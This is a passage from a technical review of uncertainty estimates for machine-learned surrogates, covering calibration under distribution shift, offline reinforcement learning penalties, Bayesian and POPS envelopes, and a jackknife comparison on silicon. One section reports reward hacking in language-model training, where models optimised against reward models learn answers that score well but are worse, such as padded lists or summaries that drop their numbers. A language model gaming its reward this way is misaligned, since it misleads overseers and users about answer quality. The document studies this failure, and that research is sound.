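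A limit can also be too wide to be useful. On MIL-53(Al), the calibrated ensemble overestimated the force errors more than the gradient-based methods did, which would stop simulations earlier than necessary. On alanine dipeptide with 29 training structures, the gradient-based methods gave the larger overestimates. No method was consistently the tightest, and all three had similar correlations on MIL-53(Al).

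Tangsali and colleagues also rescaled their uncertainties, using 100 fastbacks held out of training. On new fastbacks, this brought the intervals' coverage close to the intended level for all three methods. They point out that this is coverage at individual points on the surface. A 95% interval may miss the true pressure at 5% of the points on every car, and those points may well cluster where the flow is hardest to predict.

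Engineers often need a limit for a total, such as drag, rather than for each point. Suppose that the predicted pressure at each of 10,000 equal patches of surface has a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average pressure is 0.01. If the network makes the same error at every patch, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation of the average is 1. Treating the errors as independent can therefore understate the uncertainty of the total a hundredfold, even if the standard deviation at every point is perfect. Tangsali and colleagues therefore also computed the drag separately from each predicted field, for the ensemble and for another method that produces whole fields, and measured how much the results varied. This accounts for errors that vary together across the surface, but not for an error that all the fields share.

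### How closely the test sets resemble the training data

Most of these results come from test inputs that resemble the training inputs. Janssen and colleagues drew their training and test cases from the same evenly spread sample of starting conditions. They list this as a limitation and note that the ensemble spread may not reflect the error on other inputs. Zaverkin and colleagues took their training, calibration and test structures for alanine dipeptide from a single simulation. Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues based their training set on every tenth structure of a collection that covers the same reaction as the test set, then added structures from thinly covered regions.

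Even on inputs from the same distribution, a model can make larger errors than any found in the test. If the 33,402 test structures were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that at most about one structure in 11,000 has an error above the test maximum. Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues ran 500-picosecond simulations to check that their models conserved energy, each with five million steps of 0.1 femtoseconds. At that rate, about 450 steps in a simulation could have errors larger than any in the test. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, so these errors would probably come in a few bursts.

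The MIL-53(Al) test with 45 training structures is a partial exception. Its training and calibration structures were copies of one starting structure with small random displacements, whereas the test structures came from simulations at 600 K. The stricter calibration still raised the largest predicted uncertainty above the largest error for most test structures. This is the best evidence here that a calibrated limit can hold under some distribution shift, although it covers only one material and compares only maxima.

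Tangsali and colleagues built shifts into two of their three datasets. Besides the new car shapes, they trained networks on the flow around aircraft wing sections at angles between about −2.5° and 12.5° to the wind, and tested them up to 2.5° outside this range. They divide the factor by which the predicted uncertainty grows by the factor by which the error grows. A ratio below 1 means that a limit calibrated on familiar cases becomes too small on unfamiliar ones, even if the uncertainty rises. In the rough estimate for estate cars, the uncertainty rises by 18% and the error by 35%, which gives a ratio of 1.18/1.35, or 0.87. The ranking of the methods changed with the dataset and the property measured.

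The third dataset consists of simulated car crashes in which the thickness of 33 structural parts varies by up to 20%. The crashes with the most unusual thicknesses were not necessarily the hardest to predict, so an uncertainty based on distance from the training data could miss the hardest ones. The final test contained seven crashes. With 384,862 points on each car and 25 moments in time, this amounts to 67 million predicted positions, but they come from only seven designs, so a low error rate across them would be weak evidence of how well the model predicts a new design.

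A surrogate can also create its own distribution shift. A simulation of interstellar gas calls the chemistry surrogate repeatedly, starting each call from the previous result. Janssen and colleagues imitated this by splitting the 100 time points into blocks of ten and starting each block from the network's own prediction. On the cloud dataset, the mean error of the FullyConnected network rose from 0.035 to 0.246 dex. On the version of that dataset with varying radiation and metal content, MultiONet's mean error rose from 0.12 to 0.94 dex. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that repeated predictions drift into chemical states outside the training data. The recall of over 80% was measured on single-step predictions, so it does not establish that the ensemble spread would rise with these errors.

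## Tests where an optimizer seeks out the model's errors

A planner compares many candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and carries out the one that looks best. An action can look best because it is good or because the model overestimates its outcome. The model's errors are therefore larger at the inputs a planner picks than at random test points, and they mostly make the plan look better than it is.

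### Choosing the best of many options

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes, each truly worth 100 points. The model's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, which the model reports correctly. For a random route, the estimate is within two standard deviations, or 20 points, of the true value about 95% of the time. But the planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which averages 132 points and is practically always more than 20 points too high. If the errors instead followed a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the highest estimate would average about 180 points.

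The planner gains something by searching when the routes' true values differ. If those values also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen route is worth 123 points on average. But its estimated value averages 146, and its true value still falls outside the two-standard-deviation interval about two thirds of the time.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that if the errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$, the best-looking of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. This bound is 37 points for the 1,000 routes and 53 for a million, so a larger search alone adds limited error when tails are light. The bound also covers a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate, but only if the errors keep the same light tails given all the information the search has gathered. An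 optimizer that learns where the model overrates its options breaks this condition.

Unreported errors do far more damage. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 equally good routes cross terrain where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 50 points, but the model still reports 10. The root mean square error over all routes rises only from 10 to 11, which a test on randomly chosen routes would barely detect. Yet one of these ten routes wins about 95% of the time, and the winning route's average overestimate rises from 32 to 77 points. Subtracting three reported standard deviations from every estimate does not change which route wins, because it lowers all the scores by the same 30 points.

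### MOPO's lower bound

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. In the offline version, the policy learns from a fixed dataset without new trials. One approach uses the dataset to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then trains the policy in simulations run with that model. The policy may then learn to choose actions that earn high reward only because the model predicts their results wrongly, and no new data will correct the model.

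Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty for model error from the reward. Their theory shows what the penalty must satisfy. Let $T$ be the true dynamics, $\hat T$ the learned dynamics and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later reward. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted reward that the policy $\pi$ would collect from state $s$ in reality. Now imagine a run that follows the model for the first $j$ steps and reality afterwards. With $j=0$ its expected return is the real return $\eta(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows it approaches the return in the model, $\hat\eta(\pi)$. Going from $j$ to $j+1$ changes a single transition, and so changes the expected return by $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average of

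$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')]$$

over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model at step $j$. Adding up these changes gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

$V$ is unknown, but it is bounded. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, $V$ cannot exceed $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $d(s,a)$ be the largest difference between the two expectations that any function with values between −1 and 1 could produce. Then $|G(s,a)| \le c\,d(s,a)$. The theory assumes an *admissible error estimator*, a function $u$ with $u(s,a) \ge d(s,a)$ for every state and action. Substituting it gives

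$$\eta(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \gamma c.$$

An engineer can compute the right-hand side from the model alone, and it never exceeds the real return, however strongly the policy is optimized. For any one policy, the proof requires only that $u$ exceed $d$ on average along that policy's simulated path. But the optimizer picks the policy and favours paths where $u$ is too small, so in practice $u$ has to exceed $d$ everywhere.

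The guarantee requires a large penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so a model error of only $d = 0.01$ cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues also offer a version that measures model error as a distance between states, but it needs a limit on the slope of $V$, which they say is generally impossible to verify.

Their implementation uses something else. It trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a mean and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ for the next state, and sets

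$$u(s,a) = \max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

which they describe as the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble. They choose $\lambda$ by hand and acknowledge that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". Each network learns its variance from average squared errors, so nothing keeps $u$ above the true error. Taking the largest value helps if one network reports too little uncertainty, but not if they all do. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the networks' means, so the penalty is the same whether they predict one position or positions several metres apart.

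The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, compared with the same kind of training without it. On the twelfth, it lowered the score from 56 to 24, on a scale where an expert gets 100. A better score is not evidence that $u$ exceeded the model error, because a penalty can steer a policy away from most bad regions and still be far too small in some of them.

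### Policies trained to exploit the model

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared uncertainty penalties with the dynamics models' actual errors on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In their transfer test, they trained the models on data from one policy and tested them on data from others.

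For a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They recorded the states and actions that these policies visited in the model, loaded each pair into the physics simulator, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error.

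| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
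| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the others | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the predicted variances with the disagreement, did best or tied for best in every column. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with the true error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the data came from exploiting policies, but on Hopper it did not fall. Exploitation can therefore weaken the link between uncertainty and error, but does not always. Part of the drop on HalfCheetah may come from the true errors varying less in size, which lowers a correlation even if the uncertainty estimate is equally good.

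These correlations measure overall association, and Lu and colleagues chose them partly because they do not depend on the scale of the penalty. They therefore cannot show which multiple of a penalty would have covered the largest error. In the scatter plots of penalty against error, MOPO's penalty bunches up near its highest values. If a penalty levels off while the errors keep growing, it needs an ever larger multiple to cover them, even if it ranks most points correctly.

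In another of their tests, errors along a simulated path came as isolated spikes rather than a steady build-up, so the team tested how well each penalty flagged errors above the 99th percentile. The ensemble standard deviation had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93, meaning that a step with such a spike had a higher penalty than an ordinary step in 93% of random pairs. But ordinary steps are 99 times as common, so in a run of 10,000 steps with 100 spikes, an average spike would have about 700 ordinary steps ranked above it. Average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are spikes, averaged over flagging thresholds, was 0.25, compared with 0.01 for random flagging. The penalty is therefore informative, but a planner that relied on it would have to reject many good steps or accept some with very large errors.

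Even this test may be too easy, because the policies were trained without a penalty. Their training rewarded exploiting any error in the model, whether or not the penalty would have caught it. Training with the penalty favors the errors it misses, because only errors with a small penalty can still increase the reward.

Lu and colleagues then tuned the penalty and its multiplier for each dataset, along with the number of networks and the length of the simulated runs. This nearly doubled the average score, from 34 to 65. For Hopper, the best multiplier ranged from 4.5 to 39 across four datasets. In the theory, the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the discount and the size of the rewards, which were the same for all four, so the tuned multiplier evidently served a different purpose from the one in the proof.

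### Planners since then

Offline methods still rely on such penalties. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, list several recent methods that penalize the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. Their own method instead gives more weight to the ensemble members that predict the lowest returns, and they prove that this yields a lower bound on the real return if the ensemble contains the true dynamics. They think a large pool of well-trained models easily meets this condition, but no finite set of networks is likely to contain a robot's exact dynamics. Their theorem also covers the case where the ensemble may lack the true dynamics, but the bound is then looser. At a discount of 0.99, it loosens by more than the whole range of possible returns unless the probability that the true dynamics are missing, multiplied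 by the size of the resulting model error, is below about one in 10,000.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) proposes using a model only where its epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold, provided the model has sufficient capacity. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what happens without sufficient capacity. An agent walks down a corridor and wins a prize if it arrives when a status light is at full brightness. The light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting it takes two past readings and the model uses only one, so the model treats winning as random. Two indicator lights both turn on to signal a win. The model gives each an independent one-in-three chance of turning on, so it predicts a win with probability $p = 1/9$. When the agent wins, the error of this prediction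 is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p} \approx 2.8$ predicted standard deviations.

With ten indicator lights instead of two, $p$ falls to 1 in 59,049 and the standardized error rises to 243. The task is the same and the model makes the same kind of mistake, but its predicted standard deviation is 76 times smaller. Agents that used the predicted variance to decide when to trust the model did well with two lights, but with ten they did worse than an agent that ignored the model. Talvitie and colleagues therefore recommend computing the range between the worst and best outcomes that have nonzero probability under the model, since this range does not shrink when an outcome's predicted probability is tiny. The range still misses any outcome to which the model assigns zero probability.

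An uncertainty penalty can also fail when the goal is to avoid something other than model error. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot moving among 12 obstacles, four of which also moved. At every step, the planner compared 50 action sequences by their predicted distance to the goal plus a penalty for ensemble disagreement. Collisions rose from 26% of episodes without the penalty to 34% with the strongest one. This is weak evidence that the penalty did harm, since with 200 episodes per setting, a difference this large could arise by chance about 8% of the time if the episodes were independent. There is much stronger evidence that it did not help, because a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1% with the same model and planner. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only about 0.1. This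 does not show that disagreement tracked the model's errors badly, because a robot can hit an obstacle even when the model predicts its position perfectly.

### Reward models in language-model training

Developers often train a language model to give better answers by optimizing it against a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. This is a much wider search than choosing among 1,000 routes, because a language model can produce an enormous variety of text. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the optimization produces answers that score well but aren't good.

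*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) works out how strongly training amplifies an error in the reward model's score. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength $b$, for drifting away from the original model. The optimal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/b}$, up to a constant. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model overrates one by 2 points and scores the other correctly. After training, the overrated answer is $e^{2/b}$ times as likely as the other, which is about 7 times at $b = 1$, 55 times at $b = 0.5$ and 22,000 times at $b = 0.2$. An overrated answer too rare to appear in any random test can therefore dominate the trained model's output.

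An ensemble of reward models is a natural defence, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested it in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three model sizes, they pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each pretrained model for each of three tasks. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on held-out preference data. Reward models disagreed much more about the answers a language model gave after being trained against them than about the held-out data, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

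The team then combined the scores of five reward models at a time, using their mean, median, minimum, or mean minus one standard deviation. The last method treats one standard deviation of disagreement as a safety margin. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, a single model's picks beat the untrained policy's summaries 85% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. Picks by the mean of five models with different pretraining won 90% of the time. Most of the benefit came from averaging, since also subtracting the standard deviation made little difference. Subtracting it did slightly better than the plain mean for small summarization models, but the mean was usually at or near the top.

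Training still found errors that the members shared. About half of the answers from a dialogue model trained against the ensemble contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped their numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. Models trained against individual members changed in much the same ways, so Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the members agreed in rewarding these changes. The evidence is weaker for lists, because training against only three of the five members raised their use to around 50%, so the ensemble may have disagreed to some extent. Their explanation is that an ensemble's uncertainty is high near the boundary between good and bad answers, but training can move far beyond it, to answers that all the members score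 wrongly in the same way.

More recent experiments had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems using language models' judgments of its solutions instead of correct answers. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy first rose and then collapsed. An ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the ensemble's score kept rising.

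Afrin and Shihab prove that no formula applied to the scores alone can detect such shared errors, because an overrated answer can get the same scores as a better one. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a verified solution or a human rating.

They also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Of these problems, 44 had at least one correct candidate. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the plain mean for 12 and the mean with a penalty for disagreement for 13. The test gives no sign of a large benefit from the penalty, but it could have missed a modest one because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

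## Why a bound needs both noise and model uncertainty, and what both miss

A bound on a prediction has to cover noise in the data, model uncertainty, and the errors that all members of an ensemble share. A bound that leaves out either noise or model uncertainty can fail most of the time.

Suppose an ensemble of networks estimates depth in three places on one drive. In fog, noise in the image leaves the distance uncertain by 2.0 m, but the networks' predictions differ by only 0.2 m because they were trained on many foggy images. In an unfamiliar scene with clear air, the noise is 0.2 m and the predictions differ by 2.0 m. On a street with glass shopfronts, both values are 0.2 m, but every network places the glass 5 m too far away.

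We assume noise and model error are independent and Gaussian, and that in the first two regions the disagreement gives the correct size of the model error. The variances of the noise and model error then add, so the total standard deviation in both regions is $\sqrt{2.0^2+0.2^2} \approx 2.01$ m. The last three columns give the share of errors beyond a limit of three standard deviations.

| Region | Noise (m) | Disagreement (m) | Shared error (m) | Limit from noise alone | Limit from disagreement alone | Limit from both |
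|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Unfamiliar scene | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 76.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Glass shopfronts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Using a larger multiple does not fix a limit based on the wrong term. A limit based on disagreement alone would need a multiple of about 30 to cover the errors in fog, and the same multiple gives a limit of 60 m in the unfamiliar scene. Using whichever term is larger works better. This method does worst when the two terms are equal, in which case about 3.4% of errors exceed the limit.

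On the glass street, the limit from both terms is 0.85 m and the error is about 18 reported standard deviations. If the training data covered such streets, ordinary misfit would not produce this pattern, because training on the 5 m residuals would have raised the predicted variance. The pattern could arise, however, if the laser that supplied the labels shines through glass and measures the room behind it. The networks would then reproduce their labels well, so the residuals would be small, the networks would agree, and a held-out test with the same laser would not reveal the error.

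### Noise, disagreement and their sum in tests

In an early comparison of the two terms, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained a depth network on outdoor images from the Make3D dataset, then tested it on other Make3D images and on indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset. They estimated the model term as the variance of the predictions over 50 passes with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass.

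| Training images | Test images | Root mean square error | Mean noise variance | Mean model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The noise variance hardly changed with the amount of training data, and it was slightly lower on the indoor scenes, which looked nothing like the training images. A bound based on noise alone would have been slightly tighter where the network was least reliable. The model variance rose on the indoor scenes, but without the indoor errors nobody can tell whether it rose enough. Even on familiar images, the sum of the two variances seems too small. With all the training data, it is about 3.3, while the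 mean squared error is about 15. If the variances are in square metres, the root-mean-square error was more than twice the predicted standard deviation.

These figures are averages over pixels. Kendall and Gal also plotted accuracy after removing the most uncertain pixels, and checked calibration, but neither test isolates the largest errors. The accuracy curves for noise and model uncertainty were very similar. Kendall and Gal suggest that a network trained to output only one kind of uncertainty partly compensates for the missing one.

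Abbas and colleagues, whose small networks could not fit a wavy curve, also tested the two terms in planning on Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a high bar. The agent used a learned model to simulate several steps ahead and improve its estimates of future reward. Planning could speed up learning when the model had 64 or 128 hidden units. With 16 or 4, the model could not represent the gymnast's motion, and planning severely damaged learning.

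They then gave less weight to simulated paths with high predicted variance. A path of $h$ steps with a cumulative variance of $\sigma^2_{1:h}$ received a weight proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2_{1:h}/0.1}$, so a path with a variance of 0.35 counted one twentieth as much as one with a variance of 0.05. With the learned noise variance in this formula, even the model with 4 hidden units helped the agent learn faster than one without a model. With ensemble disagreement instead, the agent did equally well at first, but its performance collapsed later in training, probably because the ensemble's members converged on similar wrong predictions.

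Acrobot contains no randomness, so the "noise" variance here came entirely from misfit. Abbas and colleagues also combined the two terms, using 20 networks with 4 hidden units each. Throughout training, the total variance correlated more strongly with the squared error than either term did. The total was also best or tied for best among the penalties that Lu and colleagues compared on simulated robots. But Abbas and colleagues did not measure tail errors, and they measured the correlation on stored experience that the model also trained on, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar states.

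*Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures* (Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis, 2024) comes closer to the tail. It compares several methods on two simulated systems. In the first, the methods predict how strongly waves bend a ship's hull in a severe sea. The random lead-in to each wave episode is not an input to the model, so it acts as noise of roughly constant size. In the second, the methods predict the highest wave that develops from a given starting state in a simplified ocean model. This system has no noise but occasionally produces extreme waves.

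On the ship data, an ensemble of eight networks understated its errors when its uncertainty estimate came only from disagreement among the networks, as in the fog example. Adding a fitted noise term made the ensemble well calibrated. On the wave data, disagreement alone gave broadly consistent results, as expected, since those data have no noise. The exception was dropout, which gave the smallest uncertainties of all the methods with 20 input variables but understated its large errors.

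Guth and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of standardized errors, which shows the tail. But they judged the distribution by its variance and shape, and did not report the largest standardized error or count the errors beyond a chosen threshold. They had enough data to do both for the 20-variable wave model, which had 90,000 test cases.

The distribution of standardized errors also depended heavily on the share of units switched off on each pass. On the ship data, switching off 25% gave heavy tails, and switching off 75% gave reported uncertainties that were too large. The recommended 50% worked well on the same data. Without test data, an engineer would have had no way to choose among the three.

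### How a posterior narrows around the wrong model

For simple models, Bayesian regression can compute the model term directly. It starts with a range of plausible parameter values and weights each by how well it fits the data. The spread of the resulting probability distribution, called the *posterior*, is the model uncertainty. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, analysed this uncertainty when the data come from an almost noiseless simulator that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce.

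A one-parameter model shows the problem. Suppose the true function is $f(x)=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the model is $\theta x$, a straight line through the origin. With evenly spread inputs, the best fit is $\theta = 0.75$. Its root mean square error is 0.112, and its largest error is 0.25, at $x=1$, where it predicts 0.75 instead of 1.

Suppose the engineer treats the residuals as noise with standard deviation $s = 0.112$. Starting from a broad range of values, the posterior weight of $\theta$ after $N$ observations, relative to that of the best fit, is approximately

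$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{N(\theta-0.75)^2}{6s^2}\right).$$

The value $\theta = 0.8$ fits only slightly worse than 0.75. Its weight relative to 0.75 is 3.6% after 100 observations and about $10^{-145}$ after 10,000. Over the same range, the posterior standard deviation of $\theta$ falls from 0.019 to 0.0019. The error of 0.25 at $x=1$ is therefore 13 posterior standard deviations with 100 observations and 129 with 10,000. More data makes the engineer more certain of the best line but doesn't reduce that line's error.

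The reason lies in what Bayesian regression minimizes. Write $\pi(\theta)$ for a distribution over parameters and angle brackets for an average over the data. Swinburne and Perez compare two scores:

$$\mathcal{G} = -\Big\langle \ln \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \Big\rangle, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\int \big\langle \ln p(y\mid x,\theta)\big\rangle\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The *generalization error* $\mathcal{G}$ scores the combined prediction of all the parameter values. Spreading probability over several values can lower this error if each fits a different part of the data. The *expected loss* $\mathcal{L}$ scores each value separately and then averages the scores, so putting probability on any value other than the best one makes the average worse. Bayesian regression minimizes $\mathcal{L}$ plus a term that matters less as data accumulate, so it concentrates on the single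 best value.

When the noise is small, a parameter distribution that misses an observation does very badly on $\mathcal{G}$, where lower is better. If the noise has standard deviation $\epsilon$ and no plausible parameter value predicts an observation to within $r$, that observation adds about $r^2/2\epsilon^2$ to the score. For $r = 0.25$, this is about 310 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 31,000 at $\epsilon = 0.001$. Swinburne and Perez conclude that as the noise vanishes, $\mathcal{G}$ stays finite only if, for every observation, the distribution gives some probability to parameters that reproduce it.

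In the straight-line example, an engineer could add the fitted noise of 0.112 back to the prediction. Three times that noise is 0.34, which covers the largest error. This works by the same accident that lets a network's variance output absorb misfit. Swinburne and Perez want the uncertainty to be in the parameters because materials scientists often need the difference between two energies, and the errors for two similar arrangements of atoms largely cancel. Using the same parameters for both energies accounts for this cancellation, which separate error bars omit.

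### An envelope from pointwise fits

Swinburne and Perez call all the parameter values that reproduce one training point exactly its *pointwise optimal parameter set*, or POPS. Their method first fits the model to all the data in the usual way. For each training point, it then finds the parameters that reproduce that point exactly while making the overall fit worse by as little as possible. For a model that is linear in its parameters, $\theta\cdot F(x)$, the answer has a closed form:

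$$\theta_i = \theta^* + \frac{y_i - \theta^*\!\cdot F_i}{h_i}\,A F_i, \qquad h_i = F_i^\top A F_i.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the overall best fit, $F_i$ contains the features of training point $i$, and $A$ is the inverse of the average of $F_iF_i^\top$. The *leverage* $h_i$ measures how strongly the point can pull the fit towards itself. The method then encloses these pointwise fits in a box in parameter space and treats every model in the box as equally likely. The lowest and highest predictions from these models form an envelope around each prediction. For linear models, the method takes about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian regression.

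In the straight-line example, the line that passes through the training point at $x_i$ has $\theta_i = x_i$. With many training points, the box runs from almost 0 to almost 1, and the envelope at $x$ runs from almost 0 to almost $x$. The envelope contains the true value $x^2$ and does not shrink as more data are added. It can also be very wide. At $x = 0.75$, the best fit is exactly right, but the envelope runs from almost 0 to almost 0.75.

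The true value at a new input falls outside the envelope only if the input is smaller or larger than every training input. For independent inputs from the same distribution, the probability of this is $2/(N+1)$, or 2% with 100 training points. A similar count roughly limits the probability for a model with $P$ parameters. The box has two faces in each of $P$ directions, so at most about $2P$ training points determine its size. If we ignore the new point's influence on the fit and on the box's directions, the new point's own exact fit falls outside the box with a probability of at most about $2P/N$. The envelope therefore applies only to inputs like the training inputs. At $x = 1.2$, for example, its upper limit is 1.2, but the true value is 1.44.

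The main test used a model of tungsten with 1,596 parameters, which predicted the energies and forces that density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method, gives for small groups of atoms. Of 10,000 held-out values, 2% fell outside the envelope when there were far fewer training values than parameters. When there were 33 times as many training values as parameters, 0.2% fell outside, well below the rough limit of 6% for that case. The envelope was still narrow enough to be useful, since the average error predicted by models from the box was only 23% above the real one. On an alloy of four metals, the method slightly underestimated the tails of the error distribution.

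Swinburne and Perez describe the result as capturing worst-case errors extremely well. The result is good for a method without a calibration step, but a violation rate of 0.2% means that 20 in every 10,000 errors exceed the supposed worst case, and the rate does not measure by how much.

Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, applied POPS to tungsten again and drew 500 models at random from the box. 2.1% of held-out energies and 3.3% of forces fell outside the range of the models' predictions. They also applied POPS to a linear correction for MACE-MPA-0, a large network trained on materials from across the periodic table, and 1% of held-out energies fell outside the predicted range.

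An envelope from 500 randomly drawn models does not reach the worst case over such a box. A random model's prediction is a sum of many contributions, so it is roughly Gaussian, and the most extreme of 500 draws is about three standard deviations from the centre. If all of about 1,600 directions contributed equally, the most extreme model in the box would be about 69 standard deviations from the centre, and an envelope that included it would be much safer but 23 times as wide.

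The tungsten study also checked quantities outside the training data, such as the stiffness of 13 crystal structures and the energies of 11 surfaces. All 53 reference values in its tables lie within the range of the 500 models' predictions. For the surfaces, the predicted standard deviation was about four times the actual error. The results are encouraging, but the 53 values are far from independent because they all come from one fitted model.

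An envelope that contains the true function's values is not guaranteed to bound quantities computed from the predictions. In the straight-line example, the envelope contains the true values at $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1$. The true function rises by 0.19 between those points, but the lines in the box rise by at most 0.1.

### A comparison on silicon

*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (Kermode, 2026) compares POPS with two alternatives on silicon, using models with 223 and 5,476 coefficients. The new method, a *jackknife*, measures how far the coefficients move when the fit leaves out each training configuration in turn. These movements determine how the uncertainty varies from atom to atom. They shrink as data accumulate, as the width of a posterior does, so Kermode multiplies the uncertainty by a single constant, chosen on held-out data to reach the intended coverage.

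For a single training value, the jackknife and POPS differ only in how they use its leverage $h$, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The jackknife divides the value's influence on the fit by $1-h$, and POPS divides it by $h$. At $h = 0.01$, the jackknife multiplies the influence by 1.01 and POPS multiplies it by 100. POPS is therefore very sensitive to points that barely affect the ordinary fit. In the straight-line example, a label error of 0.01 at $x = 0.001$ changes the slope of the line that fits that point exactly from 0.001 to 10, so the top of the envelope at $x = 1$ rises from 1 to 10.

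At a nominal coverage of 90%, the jackknife regions contained the true force on 87% of test atoms with the smaller model and 90% with the larger one. The POPS regions contained it on 95% with one model and 84% with the other, so they were too wide for one and too narrow for the other. The comparison favours the jackknife somewhat, because it used held-out data to set its scale and POPS did not. The jackknife's coverage was close to its target on cracks, which Kermode had left out of the fit, but it was too low for the smaller model on a screw dislocation, a type of crystal defect.

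Kermode then used the same distribution of coefficients to predict 20 properties of silicon. About 19 of the nominal 95% intervals should have contained the reference value, but only 17 did with the smaller model and 15 with the larger. POPS did about as well. The Bayesian posterior did worse, even after calibration with a constant, because its relative widths were wrong.

The jackknife failed mainly on the energies of *point defects*, which are missing or extra atoms in the crystal. Both models underestimated all four of these energies:

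| Defect | Reference energy (eV) | Error, smaller model | Error, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing atom (vacancy) | 3.67 | −24% | −3% |
| Extra atom, tetrahedral site | 3.91 | −45% | −15% |
| Extra atom, hexagonal site | 3.72 | −39% | −11% |
| Extra atom, dumbbell | 3.66 | −32% | −10% |

The training set contained defects only in snapshots from hot simulations, while the test calculations let the atoms settle into their lowest-energy positions. The jackknife refits the model with one snapshot left out at a time, but leaving out one hot snapshot barely changes the fit because the others have the same bias. It therefore cannot detect an error that every relevant configuration shares, just as ensemble disagreement cannot detect the 5 m error on the glass street.

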